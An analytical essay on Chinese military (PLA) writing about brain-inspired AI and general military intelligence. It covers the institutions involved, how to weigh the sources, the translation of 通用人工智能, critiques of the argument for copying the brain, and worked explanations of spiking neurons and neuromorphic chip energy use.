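# Chinese military writing on brain-inspired AI as a route to general military intelligence

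## Who writes about brain-inspired military AI, and what the terms mean

Brain-inspired intelligence (类脑智能) is artificial intelligence whose design borrows from the brain's structure or workings. Since about 2016, authors at the universities and research academies of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have proposed it as a way to give weapons and command systems human-like judgement. In *Minds at War* (2020), the American analyst Elsa Kania found PLA writers anticipating weapons that could reason and judge about as well as a person, a prospect she thought seemed speculative. "General military intelligence" is a fair and convenient English label for such a machine, which could handle many different military tasks, but it is not a PLA term. Civilian institutes work on the same science under the China Brain Project, a national programme for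 2016 to 2030, and use much of the same vocabulary.

### The institutions

The Academy of Military Sciences (AMS) is the PLA's central research body. It traditionally worked on strategy and doctrine, but the military reforms that began in 2016 also put it in charge of the PLA's scientific research. Scientists moved into its leadership. Yang Xuejun, who works on supercomputing and AI, became president in July 2017, with the genomics researcher He Fuchu as a vice president. AMS also set up a National Innovation Institute for Defense Technology, which has institutes for AI, unmanned systems and "frontier interdisciplinary" fields such as biotechnology and quantum technology. The Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), which He Fuchu used to run, is now part of AMS. Its Institute of Military Cognition and Brain Science employs both neural engineers and medical researchers.

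The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the PLA's main technical university. According to Kania, a team there under Hu Dewen had spent more than twenty years on brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain to a machine by reading brain signals and, in some cases, stimulating the brain. Other NUDT staff work on processors. The PLA Information Engineering University contributes less to this literature. Tong Li, in its college of information systems engineering, studies intelligent information processing and how to control machines with brain signals.

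The National Defense University (NDU) trains the PLA's most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. NDU authors write mostly about how intelligent machines would change war and command, and less about how to build them. Exceptions include Hu Xiaofeng, a professor in its College of Joint Operations, who was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system.

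The CMC's Science and Technology Commission provides some of the money and sets some of the priorities. Kania describes a programme there that funds projects on military brain science, systems that imitate living things, and human enhancement.

### Three kinds of text

The boldest claims tend to appear in newspaper essays. *PLA Daily* (解放军报) is the official newspaper of the CMC, according to USC Libraries' *Jiefangjun Bao (PLA Daily)*. Most of its readers are serving soldiers and armed police. Its column "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" had published more than 70 instalments by April 2023. Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025) appeared in that column, and its English translator notes that the newspaper's editors review what they publish for agreement with military and Party positions.

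Because of that review, a reader can infer from an essay's publication that the editors saw nothing in it contrary to the Party's line and thought the subject worth officers' time. Publication does not show that any commander has adopted the idea or that anyone is paying to build it. The paper also publishes disagreement. In April 2019 Yuan Yi and two co-authors published an essay there on whether machines should make command decisions by themselves, under a title beginning "Also Discussing", a common Chinese formula for joining a debate. Kania describes positions that cannot all be doctrine: some PLA scholars warn against autonomous decisions, while others would automate at the tactical level, delegate some authority in campaigns and leave strategy to humans.

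The CMC issues PLA doctrine, while a *PLA Daily* essay comes from the two or three people who signed it. In November 2020 Xinhua, the state news agency, announced that the CMC had issued trial *Guidelines on Joint Operations*. Finkelstein (2021) identifies them in *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* as the first update of the PLA's joint doctrine in 20 years.

Bylines help show how authoritative a text is. Mattis (2015), in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends guidelines from the CNA Corporation, an American research organisation. Under them, the most authoritative PLA books usually have principal editors and an editorial committee instead of individual authors, and the relevant PLA departments have coordinated on the text. The same reasoning helps with articles. In August 2016 the CMC's Joint Staff Department published an article under its own name in the Party journal *Seeking Truth*, urging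 the PLA to exploit AI in operational command and planning. That article should count for more than any professor's essay.

In January 2020, Kania assessed PLA ideas about AI, brain science and human enhancement together, a broader subject than brain-inspired AI. She rated the ideas "relatively authoritative" because many senior scientists and strategists at AMS, NUDT and the military medical institutions had argued for them over nearly a decade, but she judged that they were unlikely to be official doctrine at that time. A PLA concept can have authority before it becomes doctrine because a prominent researcher usually coins it, others take it up and argue over it, and it may eventually enter planning documents or doctrine. One example is "mental dominance" (制脑权), which means superiority over an opponent in reasoning and decision. Two NUDT authors made the term prominent in a 2014 book, and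 *PLA Daily* was carrying essays on it by 2016, but it still had no official definition when Kania wrote.

Journal surveys summarize published results for specialists and suggest where the field should go next. *Current status and future prospects of neuromorphic computing software and hardware ecosystem*, published by Gao, Wang and colleagues in June 2026, reviews brain-inspired chips and the programs that run on them. Its abstract opens with the Internet of Things and computing on small devices, and its tone is far from that of a newspaper essay on future war. Five of the eight authors list an address at NUDT or the AMS defence innovation institute, and the others are at Tsinghua University and Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing. For an outsider, these addresses may be the most valuable part of the paper because they show who works with whom. Military medicine has its own outlets, including a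 journal that is supervised by AMS, sponsored by AMMS and circulated abroad, according to SciOpen's *Military Medical Sciences*.

An engineering paper reports something its authors built or simulated, with measurements that other laboratories can try to reproduce. It has almost no political authority, but it is the best evidence of what works. The researchers' ambitions may still go beyond their results. In *Nature* in 2019, Jing Pei and colleagues presented Tianjic, a civilian chip with a brain-inspired design, as progress toward human-level AI, though they had built only the chip. Kania remarked that it remained to be seen whether such designs would prove promising.

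Mattis warns that PLA publications often do not make clear which capabilities and doctrines actually exist. A present-tense sentence about an intelligent command system may describe a prototype, a plan or a hope.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives one reason to read the essays anyway. It argues that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI development goes in practice, and that sceptics can dismiss leaders' public statements as empty talk. What officers and defence engineers write for one another provides another source of evidence.

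### What "brain-inspired" covers

*《环球时报》专访广东省智能科学与技术研究院院长张旭* (Li, 2025) is a June 2025 interview with Zhang Xu, who heads an institute for intelligence science in Guangdong. Zhang defines brain-inspired intelligence as the use of the brain's structure and working principles to design computing systems that can perceive, understand, learn and decide. Zhang distinguishes it from both existing AI and simple imitation of the brain, and says the field's scope became reasonably settled only recently. Zhang has a stake in defining the field this way, because the interview presents it as still open, with China already leading through home-grown technology.

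The definition is wide enough to hold three quite different kinds of engineering.

Brain-inspired AI can refer to hardware such as neuromorphic chips, which are processors built from circuits that imitate neurons and the synapses between them. These circuits usually do nothing until a signal arrives, and designers often place memory next to the computing elements, or use one component for both, so that the chip uses less energy moving data. Designers hope mainly for lower power consumption and higher speed.

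A second kind consists of algorithms that borrow from neuroscience. In a spiking neural network, for instance, units exchange brief pulses over time instead of continuous values. A typical unit adds up the pulses it receives and sends one out when the total passes a threshold, so the timing of pulses can carry information. Engineers can run such a network on a neuromorphic chip or simulate it on an ordinary computer.

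The third is software that imitates the stages of thought. It is usually a cognitive architecture, a fixed arrangement of modules for perception, memory, reasoning and decision that is meant to serve many tasks. The software resembles a person psychologically, but it doesn't need to contain anything that resembles a neuron.

Chinese civilian reviewers divide the field similarly. *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, separates work inspired by brain structure, such as models of neurons and neural circuits, from work inspired by brain function, from perception to decision and control, and treats computing hardware as a third category. *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science* reports that experts at a Chinese forum agreed that disciplinary barriers still separate the study of brain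 mechanisms from algorithm design and computer building, which makes it hard to turn a finding about neurons into a working program. Progress in one area is therefore weak evidence of progress in another. For example, cutting a chip's power use to a hundredth of its rival's does not give a system judgement.

PLA authors group brain-inspired AI with other concepts that have "brain" in the name. Kania cites a 2016 *PLA Daily* article on imitating the brain, operating machines by brain signals, enhancing the brain and controlling an opponent's brain. Only imitation is brain-inspired AI in the strict sense. Brain-operated machines belong with hybrid intelligence (混合智能), which combines human and machine intelligence in one system and which PLA authors often present as a companion to brain-inspired AI.

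### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese military writing on brain-inspired AI is part of a wider discussion of "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), the PLA's term for a coming form of war in which AI is decisive. Mechanization gave armies engines and armour, and informatization, the PLA's programme since the 1990s, gave them sensors, networks and computerised command. Intelligentization, the latest stage, is supposed to hand part of the perceiving and deciding to machines. In its 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, the government told the military to speed up all three together. Nishanth P, in *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to ‘intelligentised' warfare*, reads the plan for 2026 to 2030 as a further push towards intelligentization. According to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has published no official guidance on what the concept involves or how AI fits into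 it, and definitions remain deliberately vague. Strategists and defence academics have written thousands of commentaries and journal articles on these questions, and brain-inspired AI is one of many proposals for what intelligentization should mean in practice. In one scheme that Kania cites, weapons platforms advance from informatization to low intelligentization and then to "brain-like high intelligentization".

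### The two meanings of general AI

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 causes the most trouble. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", but 通用 can mean either "general", as in a general human intellect, or "general-purpose", as in a tool with many uses. Computer engineers routinely use the second sense. For example, Qu, Ji and colleagues (2024) put 通用 in the Chinese title of *Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems* because they want common standards for a fragmented set of chips and programs.

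The 15th Five-Year Plan, of March 2026, has a clause that shows the difficulty:

> 探索通用人工智能发展路径

Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026) describes China as exploring "development paths of artificial general intelligence". Euclera, a technical-assistance project, translates the same Chinese words as "exploring pathways towards general AI" in its *15th Five-Year Plan*. They could even be translated as "explore ways to develop general-purpose AI".

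If the term is translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the clause, though brief, commits the Chinese state to seeking a machine with human-level ability. An online discussion of the clause was titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, but a participant pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" might be the better translation. With "general-purpose", the clause is industrial policy and fits the plan's next sentence, which is about developing general-purpose language models alongside models for particular industries. The newsletter *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates the term as AGI, but cautions that it need not have the connotations of the English and that "exploring pathways" implies no timetable.

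Analysts disagree about how much the ambiguity matters. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (October 2025), Matthew Johnson argued that Party and policy documents show a clear, continuing interest in AGI from 2017 onward. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* objects that much of Johnson's evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better than AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, interviewed by Mercy Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, see no real ambiguity. They say that the AI researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept as AGI, and that the two terms are interchangeable in the thousands of Chinese documents their team has studied, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

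Hannas and Chang are persuasive about AI researchers, but a term's origin does not settle what the drafters of a five-year plan meant by it twenty years later. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and assume the term means only versatile software. CSET's translation of an interview with the AI scientist Song-Chun Zhu, Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, has "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in its title, which suggests that narrower meaning, but Zhu recommends modelling human cognition as one route to such intelligence.

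The meaning of 通用 has to be judged from context in each case. An author who compares the machine with a human mind, or who switches to the Latin letters "AGI" as Rong and Hu do, almost certainly means human-level intelligence. If a military author only calls a system 通用, the safer reading is that it should serve many units or tasks. The much larger claim that the system would be an artificial commander needs separate evidence.

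### Limits of the evidence

Much of the source material is hard to check. Kania's article has well over a hundred notes, and many lead to archived or cached copies of Chinese pages. Participants in a first seminar on brain research and military-civil fusion (the state policy of sharing research between civilian and military bodies) named ten research directions for military cognition, but Kania could cite only a cached reference because the original article was no longer readily available. The PDF of the more recent *PLA Daily* issue with Rong and Hu's essay has also gone offline, though the text is still on the paper's website and several mirrors.

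Outside researchers cannot see classified work. The CMC's Science and Technology Commission appears to run a military brain science plan alongside the civilian one. No official body had announced it when Kania wrote, but she inferred it from scattered references and considered the indications robust. In 2025, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence of a top-down Chinese drive for AGI, but he acknowledged that he could not see into the defence sector. An absence of public results could mean that nothing has worked, or that the PLA does not publish its successes.

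Only a small part of this writing exists in English, and outsiders know many of the essays through an analyst's paraphrase or a single quoted sentence. Rong and Hu's essay had a well-known general as an author and appeared in the PLA's own newspaper, but the first translation came a year later, was partial, and contained errors. A fuller translation followed, made with AI assistance and edited by hand. Translators also tend to choose striking texts, so the English record probably exaggerates how much attention the PLA gives to machines that think like people, and underrepresents the duller articles on procurement, data and maintenance.

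## The argument that copying the brain leads to general military intelligence

The case for brain-inspired military AI usually comes in pieces. A neuroscientist explains why the brain is worth copying, an engineer lists the faults of existing neural networks, and a military writer describes the weapons that might follow. Put in order, the pieces make this argument:

1. Present AI is narrow, and it needs a great deal of data and power.
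2. War is open-ended and deceptive, and it supplies little usable data.
3. The human brain copes with such conditions on about 20 watts.
4. Engineers can find the principles behind this and build them into machines without a complete theory of the brain.
5. Those machines will recognise, reason and judge as people do.
6. They will therefore be general enough for war.

The clearest account of the technical steps is a civilian commentary in Chinese, *From Brain Networks to Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Yu Shan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It appeared weeks after the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go professional. Yu saw two bottlenecks in existing computers: they use too much energy, and they do badly at things people find easy, such as language or making sense of a complicated scene. A large computer often draws megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Deep learning also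 needs huge numbers of examples, while a person can learn from a few.

Huo, Gao and Qi (2023) make the same complaint in *Research on spiking neural networks for brain-inspired computing*. They describe ordinary neural networks as statistical learning driven by large amounts of data, and rate them far below the human brain on tasks that involve uncertainty or relations across space and time. Gao and Qi are military engineers at the PLA Information Engineering University.

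The argument's step about war is mostly implied. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu call uncertainty one of war's defining characteristics, but they discuss large models and never mention brain-inspired ones. The shortage of data is inferred from the facts that modern armies seldom fight each other and that an enemy hides or fakes what sensors pick up.

Yu explicitly claims that borrowing from the brain can bring AI gradually closer to human-level general intelligence. Wang Weidong, who works on AI and biomedical engineering at the PLA General Hospital, makes a stronger claim in *Brain-inspired representation and computation for similarity structure from spatiotemporal patterns* (2025), where he calls large models built on the brain's sensory coding the road one must take (必由之路) to strong AI. The brain's existence supports Yu's claim because it proves that a physical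 object can be generally intelligent on very little power. But it is not evidence that other designs must fail, and it does not show which of the brain's many features are responsible.

A prediction by He Fuchu of AMS, translated by Kania, comes closest to directly stating the argument's last step, to a machine general enough for war. He Fuchu expected brain-like information processing to bring low-power computing, active learning and autonomous decisions, and with them highly autonomous combat forces. He listed these advances without explaining how one leads to another.

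### The *PLA Daily* article of October 2016

Song Wen, Liang Ningning and Yang Kegong published an early military version of this argument in *PLA Daily* on 20 October 2016, based on an account by Tong Li of the PLA Information Engineering University. The website of *Science and Technology Daily* carries a reprint from the following week, *“脑计划”开启“智能战士”还远吗？* (2016). The headline translates roughly as "Are 'brain projects' still far from ushering in the 'intelligent warrior'?"

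Song, Liang and Yang begin with the national brain programmes of the United States, Europe, Japan and others. They write that these programmes combine brain science, which studies the brain and its diseases, with brain-inspired research, which develops AI. Their definition is almost word for word the same as one in a civilian news report on the China Brain Project that Zhejiang Online (2016) published two months earlier. They may have copied it or drawn on the same source, but in either case their starting point was civilian.

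Next comes a survey of progress. It includes new brain scanning at Harvard in 2012, work at the University of Wisconsin in 2014 on making neural activity visible, and an American contest in 2016 in which a pilot flew a drone nine metres by thought. On the brain-inspired side, the writers mention memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through them. German scientists had made a nanoscale one in 2013, and American and Australian researchers then used an array of them to imitate a memory cell. The writers conclude that "mental dominance" has become a new high ground of military competition, and they divide the military uses of brain science into four:

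| Term | Meaning | Examples in the article |
|---|---|---|
| 仿脑, imitating the brain | Using the brain's workings as a model for information systems, weapons or robots that can recognise, reason and judge like people | Robots supposedly in service in the United States, Russia and Japan |
| 脑控, control by the brain | Operating machines through brain signals | A bicycle in Japan, a car in Germany, a drone and a robot at Tong Li's university |
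| 超脑, enhancing the brain | Stimulating the brain with electromagnetic fields, ultrasound or lasers to improve intelligence, perception or attention | An American "sleepless soldier" programme that uses mild electrical stimulation |
| 控脑, controlling the brain | Interfering with a person's neural activity and thinking | None |

The Chinese terms for "control by the brain" and "control of the brain" use the same two characters in opposite order, which makes them easy to confuse in translation. The reprint does not define "control by the brain" separately, but Kania explains that it mainly means using brain-computer interfaces.

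Of the four approaches, only imitating the brain could lead to general AI, because the other three leave the thinking to people. Even when discussing imitation, the writers don't use the usual Chinese terms, "general AI" and "strong AI". They promise recognition, reasoning and judgement, but don't say how many kinds of task these would cover.

They also write that such equipment had already moved from the laboratory into military use, and that the United States, Russia, Japan and other countries had fielded highly intelligent robots of this kind. They name no robot, and no publicly known military robot of 2016 fits the description. American bomb-disposal robots such as the PackBot and Russia's mine-clearing Uran-6 worked mainly by remote control, and Japan's best-known robots were civilian. The article's own examples of brain-inspired technology are components and processors, not robots.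 Yu, writing the same year, still treated human-level general AI as a distant goal. The writers probably used "highly intelligent" loosely, for any military robot with some automatic functions. If so, they gave officers the false impression that China was behind other countries in a technology that no country had.

Some later military authors put using human brains ahead of imitating them. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, said in 2017 that the highest form of future intelligence would be a human-machine hybrid. In 2019 Wu Haitao of AMMS predicted that networks based on brain intelligence, by which Wu meant linked human brains, would inevitably surpass "weak" AI. Both statements come from Kania's translations. Like proponents of copying the brain, Liu and Wu had a low opinion of existing AI, but both described systems in which people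 supply much of the intelligence.

### Energy efficiency and generality

Moving data between processor and memory can account for nearly half of the power a conventional computer uses, and Yu has no doubt that hardware that avoids this, as the brain does, would help. But low power consumption, the main attraction of brain-inspired hardware, does not by itself give a machine judgement. Yu says the key to human-level general AI is understanding what the brain computes and how it learns.

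The 2026 survey of neuromorphic computing by Gao and colleagues indicates how far the hardware is from being general in any sense. They review its use in vision on small devices, robot navigation, scientific computing and the processing of biological signals. Of the 500 influential publications they examined from 2016 to 2026, more than 42 per cent dealt with hardware and under 5 per cent with compilers and the other software that connects a chip to its applications. Neuromorphic chips have no common instruction set, the basic list of operations that lets one program run on many processors, so the field still lacks even a general-purpose platform in the ordinary engineering sense.

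Efficiency could still matter indirectly. Yu mentions equipment that must work far from a power supply, such as a spacecraft. A drone that has lost its radio link faces a similar limit because it can use only its onboard computing power. If someone had already built a general system, an efficient chip might let a weapon carry it. Using less energy per computation might also allow much larger networks, which have often been more capable.

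That second possibility depends on being able to train large brain-inspired networks, which is hard. An ordinary network learns by gradient descent. The training program measures the error *E*, calculates how *E* would change with each connection weight *w*, and adjusts the weight by

Δ*w* = −*η* ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. Spiking units spoil the calculation because they either fire or stay silent. A tiny change in a weight usually makes no difference to the output, so the derivative is zero, and at the firing threshold the output jumps and there is no derivative at all.

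Huo and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. Programmers can replace the missing derivative with that of a smooth curve, or they can train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one. A converted network can be nearly as accurate as the original, but more accuracy is lost with larger networks and harder tasks. A more brain-like method, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, needs no labelled examples. It strengthens a connection when the sending unit fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. Huo and colleagues found that this method required too much computation for large, deep networks, and that spiking networks in general were still less accurate than ordinary ones, though the gap was narrowing. Much of the performance of the best spiking networks therefore came from the deep learning methods they were supposed to improve on.

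### Copying a brain that nobody fully understands

Neuroscientists openly admit how little they know. Mu-ming Poo, a leading designer of the China Brain Project, wrote in *Three Major Directions in Brain Science Research* (2019) that scientists understand well how single nerve cells process information but know very little about the networks of the whole brain. He thought they had only a crude understanding of functions such as thought, choice and consciousness. *An overview of brain-like computing* (2022) contains a similar admission.

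Yu answers that engineers do not have to wait. Deep neural networks differ from real brains in their connections and in how they learn, but they use one essential idea from neuroscience, that the brain processes what it sees in a series of layers. Neuroscientists had known this for a long time, and it was enough to build the networks. Yu expects other fairly basic principles to be just as useful, and gives three examples.

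The first example is the division of labour among brain regions. Problems that look different often break down into the same smaller problems, so a system can reuse well-chosen modules to solve them. Yu cites a 2012 model by Chris Eliasmith and colleagues, which had rough equivalents of the brain's visual, memory, decision and movement areas and could do several different tasks. This is the part of Yu's commentary that bears most directly on generality. The second example is the brain chemicals that change how large networks behave, which lets a fixed set of connections serve different purposes.

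The third is learning from few examples. Yu attributes this to the knowledge of the world that brains already have from evolution and earlier experience. Engineers might be able to build such knowledge into a machine.

Yu is right that useful copying can come before full understanding. But deep learning borrowed chiefly from the visual system, which neuroscientists have studied closely. A machine commander would need judgement and choice, which Poo lists among the things science understands only crudely. Success in copying the visual system is weak evidence that anyone can copy judgement and choice.

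Wang's project has the same limit. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Wang (2024) proposed a computing unit modelled on the route from the retina through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, to the visual cortex. Wang conceded that existing experiments and theories cannot easily explain how the brain's structure relates to its functions.

The 2025 paper explains how to train the unit. An early stage compresses the incoming signal into a short list of numbers, *y*. The next stage expresses *y* as a mixture of patterns from a dictionary *D*, so that *y* = *Dx*, where *x* records how much of each pattern to use. The dictionary has more patterns than *y* has numbers, so infinitely many mixtures would fit, and the program looks for the one with the fewest patterns. This imitates the cortex, where only a few of the many neurons are active at once. Later stages arrange the signals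 on maps and connect the maps through synchronised rhythms.

Much of this is ordinary deep learning. The compression stage can be a standard image-recognition network or a self-attention network, and self-attention is the central operation in large language models. The program trains it by backpropagation, the usual method of sending errors back through a network to correct its weights. Wang expects the unit to support recognition, tracking and control, but gives no test results and describes no combat use. Wang also writes that science has yet to explain how the cortex as a whole codes information, and hopes the algorithms will help. Building a model to understand the brain is sensible research, but it is not evidence that this approach is the only way to build strong AI.

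Ten years after Yu's commentary, the experts at the Chinese forum described in *Toward the Co-evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science* were less hopeful, because such findings had proved hard to turn into working programs. They still recommended borrowing from the brain, especially its varied structure and the way it learns locally, without an error signal that passes through the whole network.

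### Birds, aeroplanes and neurons

The best-known objection to copying the brain is an analogy with flight. Engineers built aeroplanes by understanding lift and thrust, and a faithful copy of a bird, with flapping wings, would have been a worse machine. The same might be true of intelligence. Chinese scientists have not settled the question. Zhang (2018), in *Brain-inspired intelligence brightens the future of AI*, calls it controversial whether AI should be brain-inspired at all. The neuroscientist Guo Aike, in *Exploring the Essence of Brain Intelligence* (2024), asks whether AI could reach "mind" by a path completely different from biological evolution, and whether there is a route without big data, vast computing power and large models.

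The usual reply, which Yu makes, is that deep learning, the great success of modern AI, also began with models of neurons. This reply has some merit. Aircraft designers could work from a theory of lift, but AI researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence, so the brain is worth studying as the only working example.

But the reply exposes a problem elsewhere in the argument, which relies on both a broad and a strict meaning of "brain-inspired". In Yu's broad sense, deep neural networks are already a brain-like form of computing. Large language models are then brain-inspired too, so advocates can't claim that AI is narrow because it ignores the brain. If the term means something stricter, such as spiking networks, they can't count the success of deep learning as a success for the brain-inspired approach. Deep learning would be more like the aeroplane, for which engineers took one rough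 idea from biology and then did whatever worked.

Yu's own leading example, AlphaGo, combined deep neural networks with Monte Carlo search, in which a computer uses its speed to simulate huge numbers of possible continuations of the game. Yu did not think the brain works that way, and credited AlphaGo's victory to the combination of the two methods.

### Does other AI stay narrow?

By late 2026 it is wrong to call AI narrow, though it was reasonable in 2016, when AlphaGo could play Go and do nothing else. One large model can now hold a conversation, translate, write and correct software, interpret images and carry out long tasks using other programs as tools. Its developers did not build a separate system for each job, and they did not base its overall structure on the brain.

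Military authors have recognized the abilities of large models. In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) write that these models have powerful language understanding and logical reasoning, and describe typical military tasks for them. They work at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that answers to the CMC but is separate from the PLA. Rong and Hu call large language models a representative form of AGI. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues lists using large language models to help design hardware as one of two emerging trends in neuromorphic computing.

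The remaining complaints are mostly about resource use and learning. Yang and colleagues criticise deep learning for using too much computing power and energy, being hard to interpret, and adapting poorly when conditions change or resources are short. The experts at the 2026 forum listed energy use, causal reasoning, generalisation across tasks and continual learning as weaknesses. The criticism of generalisation is now the weakest of these, since large models are known for carrying skills from one task to another. The criticisms of energy use, especially on small devices, and continual learning are stronger. A large model in service normally keeps the same weights, so it does not build lasting skills from experience unless its developers retrain it or give it some kind of external memory.

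Training a large model takes far more text than any person reads, but once trained, the model can often pick up a new task from a few examples or a written instruction. The need for large amounts of data therefore applies mainly to the initial training. This looks rather like Yu's account of human learning, with training on text in place of evolution and childhood. For an army, the question is whether that training covers anything like the war it has to fight, and the same question applies to a brain-inspired machine.

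Present AI is still expensive to run and slow to learn from experience, but that is the only part of the premise that still holds. It is a good reason to fund research on brain-inspired computing, which might produce cheaper machines that keep learning in the field. Any army would want those. But these weaknesses no longer support the claim that copying the brain is the only way to build a general machine, because engineers have already achieved a good deal of generality another way.

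### From human-like judgement to war

How useful a machine with human-like judgement would be in war depends on its job. Iida (2022), in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and human officers each making up for the other's weaknesses. A machine in that arrangement could be useful without handling everything a commander handles, but one that replaced the officers would have to be far more general. The texts on brain-inspired AI rarely make clear which of the two they are describing.

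Rong and Hu doubt that a machine could achieve full general military intelligence. They write that AGI is fundamentally unable to grasp the practical side of war, and that human nature, which they place at its centre, is very hard to replicate fully with any AI technology. If they are right, a spiking network would face the same limits as a language model. They offer little evidence for this sweeping claim, but it appeared in the same newspaper that had promised human-like robots in 2016.

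When PLA authors recommend imitating the brain, they treat it as the standard that machines should reach. But elsewhere, Kania reports, they worry that future battles will be too fast and complicated for commanders to follow, and conclude that human cognition will need upgrading. The 2016 article contains both views. It proposes copying the brain's judgement, stimulating the brain because its ordinary performance falls short, and attacking the enemy's brain because it is open to interference. A machine that closely reproduced human judgement might also reproduce some of these weaknesses, including a susceptibility to deception.

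## Neuromorphic chips: how they work and what defence researchers have built

Neuromorphic chips are the part of brain-inspired AI that engineers have built and measured. Researchers at NUDT and AMS have worked mainly on the network that carries signals between a chip's many small cores, and on software that spreads a spiking neural network across those cores. Their published tests use spoken digits, handwritten digits and hand gestures. Chinese civilian teams have built larger systems, including a chip that controlled a riderless bicycle and a computer with more than two billion artificial neurons.

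### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Neuroscientists have several mathematical models of a neuron, and *An overview of brain-like computing* compares five of them. The Hodgkin–Huxley model follows the sodium and potassium currents through the cell membrane. It is the closest to biology and complicated to compute. Chip designers often settle for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps track of a single number, *V*, standing for the voltage across the membrane. At each time step *t* the neuron updates that number:

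*V*(*t*) = λ*V*(*t* − 1) + *I*(*t*)

Here *I*(*t*) is the input at that step, and the leak factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old voltage remains. The neuron sends out a spike only when *V*(*t*) reaches a threshold, and its voltage then returns to zero.

Suppose the leak factor is 0.9, the threshold is 1, the voltage starts at zero and the input is a constant 0.3. The first four steps are:

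1. *V* = 0.3
2. *V* = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.57
3. *V* = 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.3 = 0.813
4. *V* = 0.9 × 0.813 + 0.3 = 1.0317, which is above the threshold, so the neuron fires and resets

The neuron then fires every fourth step for as long as the input lasts. An input of 0.6 would make it fire every second step. With a constant input of 0.1, the voltage rises towards 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 but never reaches it, so the neuron never fires.

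The leak also makes timing matter. Two isolated inputs of 0.6 will fire this neuron if they arrive three steps apart, because enough of the first is left (0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.6 ≈ 1.04), but not if they arrive four steps apart, when the voltage peaks at about 0.99. A unit in an ordinary feed-forward network has no memory of this kind, which is one reason designers hope spiking networks will suit signals that change over time, such as speech or movement.

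Designers also have to choose how spikes carry information. They can use the number of spikes in a given period (rate coding) or the exact moment of each spike (temporal coding). Rate coding is simpler, but it works poorly for fast-changing signals. It also tends to need more spikes, and each spike uses energy.

### Where the power saving comes from

A conventional computer stores a neural network's weights in memory, and the processor has to fetch them. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so at one byte each, the computer moves a megabyte whenever it runs the layer on a new input. In slides titled *类脑计算* ("Brain-inspired computing"), the Shanghai start-up Xunyi Xinghai (2026) says that moving data takes a chip more than a hundred times as much time and power as computing. The company sells an alternative to conventional computers, and its figure is much higher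 than Yu Shan's estimate, which attributed nearly half of a conventional computer's power use to data movement. Either figure would make memory a sensible place to look for savings.

The usual remedy is to give each small core its own block of memory. Zhang Wei, Ma Zhengyu and Tian Yonghong (2025), in *Current state and future perspectives of brain-inspired intelligent computing*, call this near-memory computing and give IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and Tsinghua University's Tianjic as examples. A more radical design does the arithmetic inside the memory. In an array of memristors, each memristor's conductance represents one weight. Applying a voltage to a memristor produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance. The currents on a shared wire add up, so the array computes a weighted sum without moving the weights. Zhang Wei and colleagues write that manufacturing limits still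 restrict memristor chips to small trials.

Memory takes up space on the chip and limits the size of the network that fits, so designers try to compress the stored data. *CompressedCache* describes a method that discards some information. In small tests with handwritten digits and gestures, it cut on-chip storage by 14 to 55 per cent at best, and power by 5 to 46 per cent.

Neuromorphic chips also save energy by leaving circuits idle. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a small packet containing the neuron's identity number and, in some designs, such as Zhejiang University's early Darwin chip, the time of the spike. A core that receives no packets has no inputs to add up. Engineers call this event-driven operation, and it works best when the incoming signal is mostly quiet. Event cameras suit it well because each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. If such a camera were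 pointed at an empty sky, the chip would have almost nothing to process until something flew past.

### When a spiking network needs fewer operations

On a neuromorphic chip, the amount of computation in the same layer of 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs depends heavily on how many inputs are quiet. An ordinary network multiplies each input by its weight for each output and adds up the results, which takes 1,000 × 1,000 = one million multiply-adds.

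In a spiking network an input is either 1 or 0 at any step, so there is nothing to multiply. When an input fires, the chip adds that input's weight to the voltage of each output neuron. When it doesn't fire, the chip does nothing. If the network runs for *T* steps and a fraction *p* of the inputs fires at each step, the number of additions is

1,000 × 1,000 × *T* × *p*

With 10 steps and 2 per cent of inputs firing per step, that comes to 200,000 additions. At 20 per cent it comes to two million.

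| Inputs firing at each step | Average spikes per input over 10 steps | Additions | Compared with the ordinary layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 200,000 | One fifth |
| 10% | 1 | 1,000,000 | Equal |
| 20% | 2 | 2,000,000 | Double |

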